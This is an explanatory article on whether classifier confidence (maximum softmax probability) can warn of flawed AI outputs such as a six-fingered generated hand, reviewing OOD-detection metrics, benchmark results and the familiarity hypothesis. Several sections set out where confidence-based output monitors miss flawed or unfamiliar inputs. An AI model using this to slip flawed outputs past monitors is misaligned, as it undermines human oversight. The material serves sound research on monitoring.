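# Classifier confidence as a warning sign of flawed AI outputs

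## What confidence measures and how a warning signal is tested

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as safe and unsafe. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, and with each answer they give a confidence, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the network assigns to the class it has chosen. Confidence is an appealing warning sign because it requires no extra computation. If it falls whenever a picture or a piece of text is malformed or strange, an output monitor (an automated system that scores AI outputs and decides which to pass, block or send for review) can catch bad outputs by watching for low confidence. Whether confidence does fall in such cases has to be tested.

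After a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in Tibet, a picture of a dust-covered boy trapped under rubble spread widely online. It came from an image generator, and according to *HandEval* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a key piece of evidence was the boy's hand, which appears to have six fingers. If a monitor ran a hand detector over the picture and the detector found the hand, would it give that hand a lower confidence score than an ordinary one?

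*RHanDS* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for repainting malformed hands and uses a detector's confidence as one indicator of how plausible a hand is. The malformed hands in its test set averaged 0.86, and the average rose to 0.89 after repair by the full method. *HandRefiner* (2023), an earlier repair method, raised the same kind of score from 93.4% to 94.4%. Both scores rose, as hoped, but only slightly, and averages cannot show whether the score would distinguish an individual malformed hand from good ones.

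### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class *k* and $p_k$ is the resulting probability. The probabilities add up to 1, and the largest of them is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, the usual measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a simple baseline for spotting both wrong answers and foreign inputs. (Object detectors arrive at their scores by a somewhat different route.)

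Say a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, and one photograph produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probability of cat is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. A second photograph produces the logits 2, 0.5 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.4, 1.6 and 1, so the probability of cat is 0.74. The classifier classifies both photographs as cat, but with less confidence for the second.

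Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. The logits −6, −9 and −10 give the same 0.94 as 4, 1 and 0, so softmax discards any sign that the evidence for every class was weak. The exponential also grows rapidly, so a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a lot. Raising the top logit in the first example from 4 to 6 increases the confidence to 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many of classifiers' high-confidence mistakes to this rapid growth.

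Subtracting confidence from 1 gives an anomaly score, which is meant to be higher for unusual inputs and sets off an alarm above a chosen threshold. The two photographs score 0.06 and 0.26, so a threshold of 0.20 passes the first and flags the second. Researchers call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution and inputs from a different source out-of-distribution, or OOD. *AOE* (2026) follows the typical practice of choosing a threshold that accepts about 95% of in-distribution inputs. This method needs no examples of anomalies, which is much of its appeal. However, it flags about one in twenty in-distribution inputs by design, and the threshold alone doesn't show how many anomalies it misses.

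### Unfamiliar, wrong or flawed

When an alarm of this kind goes off, the input may be unlike the training data, the classifier's answer may be wrong, or the output under inspection may be flawed, meaning that it has a defect that matters to its user. People often confuse these conditions, but each can occur without the others.

Researchers have studied unfamiliarity and error more than any other pair. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Their network correctly labelled 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. There is no clear point at which the pictures stopped resembling the training data, and a monitor that rejected everything at factor 2 as unfamiliar would discard about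 four right answers for every wrong one. The network also mislabelled some of the unaltered originals, and a monitor built to catch only unfamiliar inputs would miss those errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that monitors should be tested on whether they catch errors.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that confidence measures how strongly a network favors one of its existing labels over the others. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens to share the features that separate them. Conversely, networks trained on ImageNet are less certain about the many ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain objects from more than one class, although nothing in those photographs is unfamiliar.

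A flaw in an image is different from an error by the detector. When a hand detector reports a hand in the picture of the boy, the report is correct, because the picture does show a hand. The hand has one finger too many, but the detector has no class for that. So even if the detector's confidence tracked its own errors perfectly, it need not be low for this hand.

Text filters also show that a classifier's confidence is separate from the quality of the text it classifies. A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt or a language model's reply as safe or unsafe. If it correctly labels a harmful reply unsafe with confidence 0.99, its confidence is high even though the reply is flawed. The label signals the flaw, so an alarm that fired only on low confidence would miss it.

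What a classifier's confidence can reveal therefore depends on its classes. In *HandEval*, Wang and colleagues used MediaPipe, Google's hand-tracking software, to find and crop both good and bad hands. It located the hand in all 24,066 deliberately degraded pictures in their dataset, but this doesn't measure how many hands it misses, because pictures in which it found none could not have been included. To judge quality, they trained a separate model to choose between "good" and "bad", and rescaled the softmax probability of "good" to a score from 1 to 5. The softmax calculation is the same as before, but these classes concern the defect.

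The relation between strangeness and flaws is easiest to see in a grid. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, call an input typical if the training data represent it well and atypical if they do not; a sparrow is a typical bird and a penguin an atypical one. Their own grid sets typicality against confidence. For a monitor, the more useful comparison is with soundness:

| | Sound | Flawed |
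|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | A clear picture of a bare hand with five fingers | A fluent false statement, such as a neatly formatted citation of a paper that does not exist |
| **Atypical** | An unusual but correct picture, such as a hand in a heavy work glove | A hand whose fingers melt into one another |

Confidence might work as a flaw alarm only if it follows typicality and most outputs fall in the top left and bottom right cells. It goes wrong in the other two cells. For example, the made-up citation looks like thousands of real ones, so its surface features may not lower a classifier's confidence. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists fabricated citations among the best-known failures of language models.

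Gloves cause the opposite problem. Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, ran MediaPipe, which its developers had trained largely on bare hands, on 3,591 real photographs of operators' bare and gloved hands at an industrial saw. It found a hand in only 41% of the photographs, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that it missed many of the gloved ones, yet its average confidence on the hands it found was 0.965. On copies of the same photographs in which an image generator had added gloves, jewelry or tattoos, it found a hand in 31%, with an average confidence of 0.932. These averages make the detector look better than it is, because they leave out every hand it missed, and the setup discarded any candidate that scored below 0.5. A sound but atypical hand may therefore be missing from the results, and someone who reads only the confidence scores will see little sign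 of the problem.

The six-fingered hand belongs in the flawed column, but its row is debatable because the skin, lighting and pose may all be ordinary, with only the number of fingers wrong. For a given network, the row depends on the features it uses, and a network that learned to tell hands from everything else probably had little need to count fingers.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two ways inputs can differ from the training data. In a semantic shift, the class changes, as when a bicycle appears before a vision system that has no bicycle class. In a covariate shift, the class stays the same but the style or quality changes, as when the same system has to work at night. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines both terms formally. Under a semantic shift, the test and training labels do not overlap. Under a covariate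 shift, the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label given the image does not.

Most benchmarks for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection count an input as OOD only if its class is not in the training set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still label it as a dog. Valdenegro-Toro uses a broader definition that also counts cats and dogs as OOD if they look very different from the ones in the training set.

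Under this convention, a hand detector should stay confident when it sees a six-fingered hand, because the image still shows a hand and only its quality has changed. Li and colleagues make the same point about design. Engineers build networks so that predictions hold steady when style and quality vary, and using those predictions to detect such variation is "directly at odds" with that aim. A strong result on a benchmark of new classes is thus weak evidence that confidence will help detect extra fingers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) raises a related complaint about the field, that it is unrealistic for most applications to expect failures only from changes of class.

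Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near-OOD, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which do not. *COOkeD* (2025) relates this distinction to the two kinds of change, with near-OOD data differing only in class and far-OOD data also differing markedly in style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues take their near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects but from other classes. Their far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenery.

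The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs is less firm than the terms suggest. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues found it too hard to judge which other datasets are close to it in meaning, so they sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors handled them. Reports that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet therefore partly reflect how the datasets were sorted. The labels also differ between sources. iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, counts as far from ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5* and as near to it in Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes.

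### Scoring the alarm

Suppose now that a researcher has a classifier, a set of normal inputs and a set of anomalies, and wants to know how well the anomaly score separates them. Counting correct calls is a poor method. If anomalies are rare, an alarm that never goes off will be right nearly every time. Two other measures dominate the literature, and ten invented scores are enough to work both out:

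| Inputs | Anomaly scores (1 − confidence) |
|---|---|
| Five in-distribution | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.30 |
| Five OOD | 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. With five of each, there are 25 pairs to compare. The OOD input at 0.10 scores higher than three of the normal inputs, those at 0.15 and 0.25 outscore four each, and those at 0.40 and 0.60 outscore all five. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less useful for running a monitor at one particular threshold.

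FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the alarm accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only five normal inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.30. Three of the five OOD inputs (0.10, 0.15 and 0.25) are then accepted as normal, which gives an FPR95 of 60%.

The same ten scores give a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.84 and an alarm that misses three anomalies in five. The high miss rate is due to one normal input that scored 0.30 because the classifier happened to give it low confidence. If it had scored 0.13, AUROC would have risen only to 0.92, while FPR95 would have dropped to 20%. Real test sets have thousands of inputs, so no single one matters this much, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the least confident normal inputs.

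Papers define FPR95 in different ways, so their figures may not be comparable. Li and colleagues use the definition just given. Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that set off the alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, that version is 40%. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, but Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that it is not ideal when anomalies are far rarer than normal inputs, as one hopes they are among the outputs of a working AI system.

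Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, not on whether the classifier is calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. The scores can be ordered well even when calibration is very poor. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91% even though the images contained no digits. Real digits mostly got even higher confidence, and the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.90.

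## How often confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs: the benchmark record

On the benchmarks that researchers use most, classifiers are less confident on average when inputs are unfamiliar, and the size of the drop depends on what the classifier learned to tell apart. In several recent tests outside those benchmarks, classifiers were often more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones.

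### The original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well MSP detects a classifier's mistakes and inputs from unfamiliar sources, using image, text and speech classifiers. For mistakes, they ran each trained classifier on its ordinary test set and measured how well MSP separated right answers from wrong ones. For unfamiliar inputs, they added inputs from other datasets and measured how well MSP separated those from the ordinary test inputs.

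MSP detected mistakes well, with an AUROC of 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. On text, its AUROC was 0.82 for a classifier that judged film reviews as positive or negative, and 0.96 for one that labelled the part of speech of each word in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Average confidence in wrong answers was still high, at 86% for the digits and 80% for CIFAR-10. MSP could distinguish these answers only because confidence in correct ones was usually even higher.

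Because mistakes are rare, Hendrycks and Gimpel also computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over different thresholds. MSP scored 0.43 at detecting mistakes on CIFAR-10. Random alarms would have scored about 0.05, since about 5% of the classifier's answers were wrong. Although MSP had an AUROC of 0.93, on average more than half of its alarms would be false.

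Here are some of their results for unfamiliar inputs:

| Classifier's training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.88 |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |
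| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 65% | 0.75 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Blog posts | 93% | 0.61 |

Most of these AUROCs are high, even in some cases where the classifier gave unfamiliar inputs very high confidence, as the digit classifier did with noise. How strange an input looks to a person does not reliably predict the result. The CIFAR-100 classifier, for example, gave higher confidence to random static than to photographs of real places.

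Blog posts were the hardest case because the classifier treated them almost like newspaper text. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that blogs are closer in style to newspaper writing than tweets are.

### The standard benchmark

OpenOOD makes results comparable by fixing both the classifiers and the test sets. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, used it to compare a new method with MSP and other existing ones. Each method scores the outputs or internal activity of the same trained network without changing it. The CIFAR-100 tests use the same OOD images as the CIFAR-10 tests, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as OOD data. For ImageNet networks, SSB-hard and NINCO serve as near-OOD data, and iNaturalist, a texture collection and OpenImage-O serve as far-OOD data.

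MSP scored as follows on these sets:

| Training data | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 48% | 0.91 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 55% | 0.78 | 59% |
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) | 0.76 | 66% | 0.85 | 51% |

OpenOOD's FPR95 is the share of familiar images that a monitor would wrongly flag if it were set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. That share is about two-thirds in the ImageNet near-OOD test and nearly a third even in the easiest test in the table. A monitor with that many false alarms would be impractical, and a less sensitive one would miss more of the unfamiliar images.

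Far-OOD images were easier to detect than near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but slightly harder for CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figures come from a convolutional network, the older standard design for images. Transformers, a newer design, made little difference. The two tested scored 0.74 and 0.77 on the near-OOD sets, and both scored 0.86 on the far-OOD sets.

How MSP compares with other methods also depends on the kind of input. On ImageNet, it had a higher AUROC than six of the ten existing alternatives in the comparison on near-OOD images, but higher than only two on far-OOD images. The highest AUROC among the ten was 0.81 on near-OOD images and 0.97 on far-OOD images.

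### When the classes look alike

MSP's near-OOD results get worse from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 to ImageNet, as the number of classes grows. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. When many classes look alike, the softmax spreads probability among them, so an ordinary picture can get low confidence because its exact class is hard to determine.

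A dog-breed classifier might give a clear photograph of a Norfolk terrier logits of 6 for Norfolk terrier, 5.8 for Norwich terrier and 5.5 for Border terrier, with all other classes too low to matter. The softmax then gives Norfolk terrier a probability of only 0.41. An animal of a kind absent from the training data might produce a top logit of only 3 and a runner-up of 1, but with no third class close, the confidence is 0.88. An alarm based on maximum softmax probability (MSP) would flag the terrier and pass the unknown animal. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the largest logit instead, which would correctly rank the terrier above the unknown animal.

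To test this at scale, they took networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, which has about 22,000 classes, and showed them species that do not appear in it. MSP's average AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.55 for all three types of network, barely better than guessing. It was below 0.5 for amphibians, arachnids, fish, insects, mammals and mollusks, so a random picture of an unseen fish, for example, was more likely than not to get higher confidence than a random picture from a familiar class. AUROC was higher for plants, fungi and microscopic life, at 0.64 to 0.76. Using the largest logit instead of MSP raised the average to about 0.62, so crowded classes explain only part of the failure.

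### Tests on food, medicine and leaves

CIFAR and ImageNet were not designed for this kind of test. Some of the OOD collections that researchers pair with ImageNet contain ImageNet objects, such as airplanes in pictures of the sky. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) built a cleaner alternative by photographing objects as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. The dataset has more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly foods. They trained networks for four sorting tasks: 7 classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 classes of undamaged food.

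The networks classified familiar objects correctly 93% to 96% of the time, and the average gap between their confidence and accuracy was below 5 percentage points. Krumpl and colleagues then tested them on four categories of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input. Near-OOD inputs were other foods, and far-OOD inputs were non-food objects such as glass and stones. Extreme-OOD inputs came from outside collections, including ImageNet and iNaturalist. Synthetic inputs imitated camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors.

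Averaged over the four tasks and two types of network, MSP's results were:

| Foreign inputs | AUROC | Accepted when 95% of good items pass (FPR95) | Accepted when 99% of good items pass (FPR99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.80 | 69% | 88% |
| Far | 0.86 | 61% | 83% |
| Extreme | 0.81 | 57% | 76% |
| Synthetic | 0.78 | 62% | 80% |

This FPR95 is not comparable with OpenOOD's. Krumpl and colleagues added the stricter FPR99 because throwing away 5% of good products is usually unacceptable in food sorting. MSP ranked 20th out of 22 methods on FPR99.

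A slightly smaller share of the extreme inputs than of the far-OOD objects got past the 95% threshold, yet the AUROC for the extreme inputs was lower. This can happen if the extreme inputs that get through tend to have very high confidence, above that of many good items. The network apparently assigned very high confidence to some images that had nothing to do with food.

A later paper, *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), compared methods across ordinary photographs, medical images and the sorting tasks. MSP's AUROC, averaged over near, far and extreme inputs, was between 0.78 and 0.88 on the three OpenOOD training sets. On medical images, it was 0.69 for brain scans, 0.64 for tissue slides and 0.40 for video taken inside the body during surgery. It was also 0.40 for wheat.

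A detector with an AUROC of 0.40 does worse than chance, because it tends to flag familiar inputs before unfamiliar ones. Reversing its ranking would help only if the user knew in advance that the ranking was backwards. The paper also found that several scores computed from logits performed worse on extreme inputs in some settings, and concludes that a larger change in subject matter does not necessarily make detection easier.

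The sorting tasks also suggest that the number of classes matters less than what the network had to learn. MSP did badly with 12 varieties of wheat but reached 0.91 with 324 classes of food. Li and colleagues argue that confidence only measures preference among existing labels. That would fit the wheat result, since a pebble may happen to strongly show the features the network uses to identify one variety.

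In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) found a similar failure in a classifier with only five classes. It sorted photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases, with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 93%. Shah then tested it on images of cars, textures and flowers, expecting the flowers to be hardest because they look most like leaves. MSP's AUROC was 0.78 for textures, but 0.48 for cars and 0.42 for flowers. The FPR95 for both cars and flowers was 100%, the worst possible value. In one example, the classifier assigned a flower to one of its leaf classes with almost full confidence.

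This was a small study of a single dataset, and Shah gives two figures for flowers, 0.42 in the table of results and 0.58 in a later analysis, both of which are poor. The later analysis also found that the distance between a flower and the nearest training images, measured using the same network's internal features, gave an AUROC of 0.81. So those features distinguished flowers from leaves, but most of that information was lost by the time the network produced a confidence.

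Researchers who introduce a new method have an obvious reason to choose tests on which the old one performs poorly. However, MSP has no settings that a rival could tune badly, and Shah's study was not written to promote a new method. The low scores are most likely real, though they do not show how common such cases are in practice.

### Catching mistakes and catching strangers

MSP has a much better record at detecting the classifier's mistakes than at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When two classes score almost equally, softmax confidence falls and the classifier is more likely to choose the wrong one. Low confidence on the Norfolk terrier in the earlier example was a false alarm for a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar animals, but it was a reasonable warning of a possible mistake, because the classifier could easily have named the wrong breed.

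In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) tested how well a large set of scores detects mistakes and, separately, how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and adapted an existing transformer, using several training methods and four image datasets. To test for mistakes, they compared the scores for right and wrong answers on familiar images. To test for unfamiliarity, they compared the scores for OOD images with those for correctly classified familiar images only, so that a score got no credit for flagging ordinary mistakes.

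Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities, including MSP, were consistently among the best at catching mistakes with both networks. On unfamiliar images, other scores usually ranked highest, and which ones did depended on the network. Methods that use the geometry of the internal features did best on the convolutional network when the images were very different from the training data, while methods based on gradients or on reconstructing the features tended to do best on the transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network has learned matter more than how sophisticated the score is. Their main results only rank the scores against each other, so they don't show how well each would work as a warning.

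Those rankings use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which, unlike AUROC, takes account of both how often the classifier is wrong and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gives five answers that, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. A monitor that accepts only the most confident answer has an error rate of 0. If it accepts the top two, three, four or five, the rate is 0, 1/3, 1/4 or 2/5 respectively. The AURC is the average of these five rates, about 0.20. Lower is better, and a classifier can improve its AURC by making fewer mistakes or by ranking its mistakes lower in confidence.

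Jaeger and colleagues recommended this measure in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They wanted researchers to compare all such methods by how well they prevent failures, whatever the cause. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the paper's tests showed that simple baselines such as MSP often beat more complex methods.

Traub and colleagues objected in 2024 that AURC does not properly reflect the performance of the whole system. Their version divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all answers, not just accepted ones. A single confident mistake therefore counts for less than it does in AURC when the monitor has accepted only a few answers. In the example, the five values become 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, which average 0.16. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both measures.

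They also describe a 2023 study by Bungert and colleagues on skin images, chest X-rays, microscope images and lung scans. The researchers tested how well different scores detected mistakes after realistic changes such as image noise, a different data source or an unseen form of a disease. None of the advanced scores consistently beat MSP, though all the results varied a lot with the dataset and the type of change.

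For the difference in actual numbers, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested classifiers that recognize human actions from video and from the motion between frames. They compared MSP with two scores designed for OOD detection, the largest logit and the energy score, which combines all the logits. The AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers were:

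| Video dataset | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| HAC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

MSP was clearly the best method on three datasets and tied for best on the fourth. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers also accepted between 52% and 77% of the wrong ones.

Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar (OOD) inputs can make its mistakes on familiar inputs harder to detect. In outlier exposure, developers show the classifier many unfamiliar images during training and teach it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them. This improves OOD detection, but Liu and colleagues explain that it also squeezes the confidence scores of familiar inputs closer together, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. A developer who chooses a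 method from an OOD leaderboard may therefore get a monitor that misses more of the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs.

### Sound pictures of other things

Nearly all the OOD images in these tests are normal pictures of things the classifier wasn't trained to recognize, such as a car shown to a leaf classifier. A monitor for AI outputs often has to catch defective versions of familiar things instead, such as the six-fingered hand, which OpenOOD would not count as OOD.

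ICONIC-444 comes closer to testing classifiers on defects. Its synthetic inputs include broken images, 62% of which MSP accepted at the usual threshold. The dataset also has 53 classes of objects that the researchers deliberately damaged, painted or burned, such as pasta with drilled holes or small colored dots. In the task with 324 classes of undamaged food, the near-OOD inputs are damaged foods, substandard products such as rancid items, and nutshells, all of which were left out of training.

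The near-OOD results in the ICONIC-444 table combine this task with the other three, where most of the near-OOD inputs are different foods. The later paper reports an AUROC of 0.91 for this task alone, averaging the near, far and extreme results with equal weights. Since no AUROC can be higher than 1, the near-OOD result must have been at least about 0.72. Confidence therefore tended to fall on this mixture of damaged food, substandard food and shells, though the figure does not separate the defects from the shells.

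Even if the defects account for much of that result, it may not carry over to a hand detector, which has little need to count fingers. A network that tells 324 foods apart, by contrast, has to use fine details of color, shape and surface, and damage changes those details.

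## Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training does nothing to lower a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but confidence still falls on most standard benchmarks. The best-supported explanation is based on the features a network learns, and it also suggests when confidence will stay high.

### Fewer familiar features

An image classifier converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, before its last layer computes the class scores, or logits. Each feature responds to a pattern, such as fur or a wheel, and its value, or activation, is typically near zero when that pattern is absent. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of these activations, so fur might add to the logit for cat and a wheel to the logit for truck. An unknown kind of object tends to contain fewer of the patterns that count towards any class, so all the logits are smaller and closer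 together.

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed that detectors based on the largest logit work mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features, and that the presence of new features contributes little. They called this the familiarity hypothesis.

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces logits of 6 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit, which gives a confidence of 0.99. If an unfamiliar animal activates the same features half as strongly, the logits become 3, 0.5 and 0 (ignoring the constants that networks usually add), and confidence falls to 0.88. At a quarter strength, confidence is 0.66. With no activation at all, it is 1/3, the lowest value possible with three classes.

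Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features had an activation above 1 for each picture. The average was about ten for pictures from the six training classes and about six for pictures from the other four.

They then used photographs of eight familiar kinds of object, such as boats and dogs, and seven unfamiliar kinds, such as cars and sofas. They blurred the object in each familiar photograph and recorded which activations changed, to separate features that respond to the object from features that respond to the background. In the unfamiliar photograph with the lowest top logit, features that normally detect an object and add to the logit contributed 6.2 less than in a typical familiar photograph. All other features that respond to the object together contributed 1.3 less.

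A monitor that responds to missing features would also raise false alarms about familiar objects that are partly hidden. In the same experiment, the AUROC for telling familiar objects from unfamiliar ones fell from a modest 0.67 to 0.54 when the familiar objects were blurred.

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that training on more classes would help, because the network would learn more specific features. With ten familiar and ten unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. This may partly explain why MSP did much better in the sorting task with 324 foods than in the one with 12 varieties of wheat.

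The hypothesis concerns the largest logit, whereas confidence, measured as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), depends on the differences between logits. In Dietterich and Guyer's tests, the AUROC for MSP was at most about 0.03 lower than for the largest logit on each of five sets of classes, so the same explanation probably covers much of what MSP detects.

Unfamiliar inputs do not always produce weak activations. Schultheiss, Käding and colleagues describe a picture from a new category that strongly activated a different set of features from those typical of a known class. The classifier's confidence then depends on how its last layer happens to weight those features.

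In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) built an anomaly detector with two scores. One measures how far a picture's features are from those of normal pictures. The other measures how much of the picture the network's computation leaves unexplained, which is meant to capture content that the network has no features for. Adding the second score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. This fits the hypothesis, since a detector that relied on familiar features had been missing novel ones.

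Small defects are especially hard for detectors of this kind, because a scratched product still has nearly all its familiar features. On MVTec, a set of photographs of normal and defective products, an earlier detector based on familiarity had an AUROC of 0.86, and Sivaprasad and Fritz reached 0.89 by adding their second score. PatchCore, which compares small patches of a picture with patches from normal pictures, reached 0.99. None of these detectors uses classifier confidence, but confidence depends on the same kind of features.

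### Missing parts and extra parts

The familiarity hypothesis suggests how confidence might respond to malformed images, though Dietterich and Guyer did not test this inference. If confidence falls because familiar features are missing, it should fall for a hand without a thumb. A hand with a sixth finger still has all the features of an ordinary hand, so confidence need not fall, and it might even rise if the extra finger activates the finger features more strongly. Fingers that melt into one another would be more like the missing thumb, because the edges between them disappear.

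Dietterich and Guyer similarly argue that if a picture contains a familiar object and a novel one, the familiar object activates its usual features and the largest logit stays high, so the detector misses the novel object.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a computer search to produce strange images that classifiers labelled with high confidence. Many of these images repeated one pattern many times. Removing some of the copies slightly lowered confidence in many cases, so the extra copies had been raising it. The researchers argue that a network that had learned an object's overall structure should give lower confidence to a picture with many pairs of fox ears, and conclude that networks tend to learn parts and textures instead.

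That result came from abstract patterns and an old network, so it may not carry over to a modern hand detector. A detector could learn a feature for the outline of a whole hand, which a sixth finger would disturb. A missing finger might also have little effect if the remaining four already activate the finger features strongly. The prediction therefore describes a tendency whose strength will depend on the detector.

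### Uncertainty about the class is not unfamiliarity

The familiarity hypothesis explains why confidence often works. The cat-dog classifier shown an airplane, the earlier example from Li and colleagues, illustrates why it can't be relied on to work. Uncertainty about the class and unfamiliarity are different quantities, and the difference is easy to write down:

$$P(\text{cat} \mid x) = P(\text{cat or dog} \mid x) \times P(\text{cat} \mid x,\ \text{cat or dog})$$

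Here $x$ is the picture. The first factor on the right is the chance that the picture shows either animal, which should be almost zero for an airplane. The second is the chance that the animal is a cat, given that it is one of the two. A softmax over two classes estimates only the second factor, because its probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the picture shows.

Suppose the network distinguishes cats from dogs partly by cats' pointed ears, and the airplane's tail fin activates the same feature. The logits for the airplane might be 5 for cat and 1 for dog, which gives a confidence of 0.98. A photograph of a cat beside a dog might produce 5 for both, which gives 0.50. An alarm based on low confidence would flag the photograph of the cat and dog but miss the airplane.

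Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. They also trained a larger network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because nothing in the training data required it to distinguish dogs from cats.

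They then looked for both kinds of error in networks trained on ImageNet. To find familiar inputs with high uncertainty, they used human annotations to pick out ImageNet photographs that fit more than one label. These photographs came from the same source as the training data, so flagging them as unfamiliar would be a mistake. Scores based on logits had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when used to distinguish them from pictures of unfamiliar classes in the ImageNet-OOD collection.

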